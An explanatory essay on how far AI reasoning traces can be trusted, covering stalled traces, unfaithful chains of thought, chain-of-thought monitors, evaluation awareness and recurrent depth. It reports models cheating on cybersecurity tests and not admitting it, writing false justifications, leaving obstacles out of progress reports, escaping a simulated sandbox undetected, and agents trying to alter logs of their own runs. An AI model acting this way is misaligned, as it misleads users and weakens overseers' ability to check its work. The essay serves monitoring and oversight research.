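| A record of causes | What led the model to this answer or action? | Text written after the model has settled on an answer may look like the route to it |

### Proofs, checks and progress reports

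A valid proof is valid regardless of how the model found it. In its trace on x² + xy + y² = 91, GPT-5 shows that y can take only 23 values and tests each one. Those steps prove that there are 24 solutions, so a reader can ignore the rest of the trace.

OpenAI published ten solutions to open mathematical problems by an internal version of its model Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* reports that each came with a proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, and a separate walkthrough of the model's reasoning. The Lean proof establishes the theorem even if the walkthrough contains errors, provided that the formal statement matches the intended one.

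Without a proof, a reader has to judge how likely the answer is to be right, and a long list of checks can be misleading. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that a check approves every right answer and 70% of wrong ones. After one approval, the chance that the answer is right is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.85

If an answer has an 85% chance of being correct after one check approves it, nine more approvals would raise that chance to over 99% if the checks made independent mistakes, but would leave it at 85% if they all used the same method and missed the same errors. A stalled trace can contain all ten checks, and the reader has to look at what each one did to tell which figure applies.

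A stall makes the visible reasoning less reliable, especially as a report of progress, because the model can keep writing without reducing the work that remains. A running count can rise even when the steps don't support it, and a statement that the task is half finished can remain in the text through repeated failed attempts.

Stalled text is sometimes a more accurate record of what caused the model's output than it appears to be. In a loop, for example, the repeated sentences help produce the next one. A fluent explanation that the model writes after committing to an answer may influence the result much less.

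### Does writing the text do the work?

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's reasoning takes place through its text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay that draws on interviews, presents both sides. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares the text to mumbling that jogs the memory. He hypothesizes that the words make the model more likely to retrieve and piece together something like a solution, but need not describe how it does so.

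Several experiments suggest that much of the visible reasoning is narration or filler. In 2025, Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then gave a correct solution. William Merrill and colleagues showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Weiyan Shi and colleagues reported in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps that open models wrote on mathematics benchmarks barely affected the answer.

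Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that the model reasons in its chain of thought much as a person would. His example is OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Readers can't check his claim against the original trace, because OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Bubeck also told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results on puzzles came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 don't have.

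Independently of OpenAI's account, the way language models are built gives a reason to think that some written reasoning is necessary computation. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in a frontier model, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers provide, the model has to write down an intermediate result and feed it back through the layers. A string of dots gives the model more places to compute in parallel, but the dots can't carry a result back to the first layer because they are all the same. Dots can therefore replace text only when the calculation does not need a long sequence of dependent steps.

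Shi's finding is also consistent with some of the text being useful. If 30% to 60% of steps had little effect, the other 40% to 70% had more. Even some of the steps with little effect may have been useful, because if a trace derives the same result twice, deleting either derivation may change nothing, although the model needed one of them.

Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 often committed to an answer early, and most of what followed was unnecessary. On competition mathematics, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers that gpt-oss-20b had written before it committed to an answer, and this often changed the answer it gave when forced to respond. This is evidence that the written reasoning affected the answer. A single trace can also contain both kinds of text, with necessary work before the model commits to an answer and narration afterward.

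Readers may be wrong to assume that a problem is too hard for a new model to solve without visible steps, even if it was too hard for earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the test solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

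### What can a trace leave out?

Even when a model needs its text to calculate, the text may not reveal why it chose an answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints about the answer. When the hint changed the response, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, and the models often wrote false justifications for their choices.

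The rest of a trace can be true even if it leaves out a hint. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a test because they didn't mention the hint passed other tests of faithfulness. A student who looks at the answer and then works out a correct derivation has made a sound argument, even though it doesn't fully record how they got there.

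AISI found similar omissions when models cheated on cybersecurity tests, for example by looking up answers online. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each, and all five cheated. The models often wrote nothing about cheating in their chains of thought, so a trace that doesn't mention it is weak evidence of good conduct. When asked, they admitted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. In some traces, the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

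AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone. Some wrote very little reasoning before the steps in question, because models control how much they write for each action.

Omissions also affect progress reports. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. If an obstacle has stalled an agent, a report that omits it may contain no false statement and still give the user no reason to step in.

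### What happens when a monitor reads the reasoning?

Developers use traces for safety as well as for checking answers. A monitor, usually another language model, reads an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and flags anything that looks wrong. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This definition covers ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions, so an undetectable stall is also a failure of monitorability.

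Reasoning traces have already helped in a real investigation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an inquiry after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that the work would have been much harder without chain-of-thought transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

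But more text can make a monitor worse. In a simulated security exercise by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame, which reports the test, notes that OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline.

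The additional misses must have something to do with the added text, because the same monitor read both versions of the records. AISI points to the risk that models from one family share blind spots, but a blind spot about the actions would have affected both versions, so it can't fully explain the difference. The monitor may have accepted a plausible justification, perhaps more readily because a closely related model wrote it, or the violation may have been harder to pick out in the longer record. Monitors from other companies could help distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning.

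Despite this result, reading chains of thought can help monitors. Other researchers, presenting at the machine-learning conference ICML, found cases in which the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. One safeguard is to run the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning added, and act on an alarm from either run. At the rates in AISI's test, this would miss at most 19% of violations, though it would also produce more false alarms.

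Another weakness of monitoring tests is that models may recognise them as tests. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. According to Exame, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes of real use that OpenAI analysed from Codex, its coding agent. If a model writes or acts differently when it suspects a test, a monitor's score on that test may not carry over to ordinary work. The percentages count only suspicions that the models wrote down, so they could understate how often the models told the two settings apart.

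### Is the reasoning becoming harder to monitor?

AISI tracked several properties that make monitoring possible and reported in December 2026 that many are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a wider audience and stresses that developers can't yet guarantee agents will behave as intended.

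One of these changes is that models can solve harder problems without written working. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do this across tens of thousands of words of reasoning. The test did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

OpenAI measured a similar ability on more than 13,000 tasks by asking models to change how they wrote their reasoning. The Financial Express article *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

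| Model | Followed the instruction about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A high score is bad for monitoring because it means the text depends less on the work and more on what the model has reason to write. In some of OpenAI's tests, Astra also wrote much less when told that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. But Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra can't consistently obscure its methods on complicated problems. This fits the argument that models have to do long calculations in the text.

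AISI also tested a monitor that was given only the models' actions as they tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the least protected version, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Across all versions, it refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the least protected version, it escaped undetected in about 16% of its runs there. The monitor caught almost every case that required the most complex actions.

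These results concern what models can do in tests and don't show that models usually hide their work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that behaves better can still be harder to check. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

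If a model stopped writing out work it doesn't need to write down, its trace would contain fewer redundant checks, and the remaining text might be more informative. But a text-based stall detector would have less text to analyze, and a short trace could mean either that the model solved the problem efficiently or that it had difficulties it didn't write down.

### How recurrent depth moves work out of the text

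In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in Astra. The technique sends a model's activations through some of its layers more than once before the model writes the next token. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reproduces TechCrunch's account of the report.

Astral Codex Ten explains it with a model that has four layers. Normally, the activations pass through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the middle two layers run three times, the sequence becomes

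1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model still has only four layers' worth of learned knowledge, but each token now gets eight steps of processing. In general, if a model has L layers and runs a block of b of them r times, the depth per token is

D = L + b(r − 1)

which here gives 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. Greater depth reduces how much the model has to write. Suppose that a calculation needs 1,000 steps in sequence.

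| Depth per token | Passes needed | Fewest tokens written before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9 |
| 200 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

These are minimums, and models normally write far more. A reader could also understand very little from a handful of tokens. The table shows only that a deeper model can do more computation between written tokens, and that a deep enough model doesn't need the text to do the calculation.

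OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report "confused", but Infobae notes that he did not deny the use of greater depth. He also wrote that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten reads this as an argument that Astra's loops are no more worrying than the extra layers developers have been adding to models for years. That is a reasonable defence of Astra's present design, since a monitor cannot read what happens in an ordinary model's extra layers either.

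The critics worry more about future models. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, but warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Greenblatt fears a model that reasons almost entirely in its activations, though there are practical obstacles to building one. According to Astral Codex Ten, developers can't yet train a model to loop until it has finished a problem, partly because models learn much of their reasoning from human text, and each extra loop uses computation that could have been used to generate more written tokens.

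Astra's monitorability fell substantially compared with earlier models, according to OpenAI's system card. The Stack reports that AISI's independent review also found Astra's reasoning more opaque. It is unclear how much recurrent depth contributed, because the jump from problems that take a student 6 minutes to ones that take 40 came with a model that was more capable in many ways, and a student's time can't be converted into a number of layers.

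Recurrence could also hide stalls. The small looped models that Lai and colleagues studied sometimes lingered on an almost correct answer while their hidden state barely changed, without producing any text that would show the delay. In a model that mixes loops with written steps, limiting the number of loops per token would keep each delay short. But if the model repeated the same unsuccessful attempt inside its activations before each new token, a detector that looks for repeated sentences would miss the repetition.

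### What can a careful reader do?

A reader can check for progress by asking what each step ruled out. For the equation x² + xy + y² = 91, the reader can write the number of values of y still possible beside each paragraph. If that number stays at 23 for three paragraphs, the reasoning may have stalled, however varied the paragraphs are. Necessary work can also leave the number unchanged for a while, so one such stretch is a reason to look more closely rather than to stop the model. When there are no cases to eliminate, the reader can ask what the latest paragraph establishes that the earlier ones did not.

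A reader needs the original trace to tell reliably how many attempts failed. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. Most users therefore see at best a summary, which may leave out some failed attempts.

Checking one result independently is possible even without the trace. The result should be one that the answer depends on, and the method should differ from the model's. The count of 24 solutions offers a good example. If (x, y) solves the equation, so does (−y, x + y), because

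y² − y(x + y) + (x + y)² = x² + xy + y²

Repeating this step from (1, 9) gives (−9, 10), (−10, 1), (−1, −9), (9, −10), (10, −1) and then (1, 9) again. All solutions fall into groups of six like this one, so the total must be a multiple of six. An answer of 22 would be wrong regardless of the reasoning in the trace. An answer of 24 passes this test, but so would 18, so passing doesn't prove that 24 is correct.

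For a long list, a reader can check a random sample. If a share f of the entries is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n random checks is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one entry in ten is wrong, checking one entry at random has a 10% chance of finding an error, checking ten has a 65% chance, and checking 22 has a 90% chance. But sampling the list can't reveal a missing item, such as the number 19 in the invented tally of primes.

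An agent's report needs to be checked against its log. A program can compare every file, but even a quick check by hand is useful. Suppose an agent has skipped 113 of 240 files, as one did in OverclaimBench, and reports that it read them all. A user who picks three of the 240 files at random and searches for them in the log has an 85% chance of finding at least one that the agent never opened. The software that runs the agent should write the log and store it where the agent can't edit it, because OpenAI found that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs.
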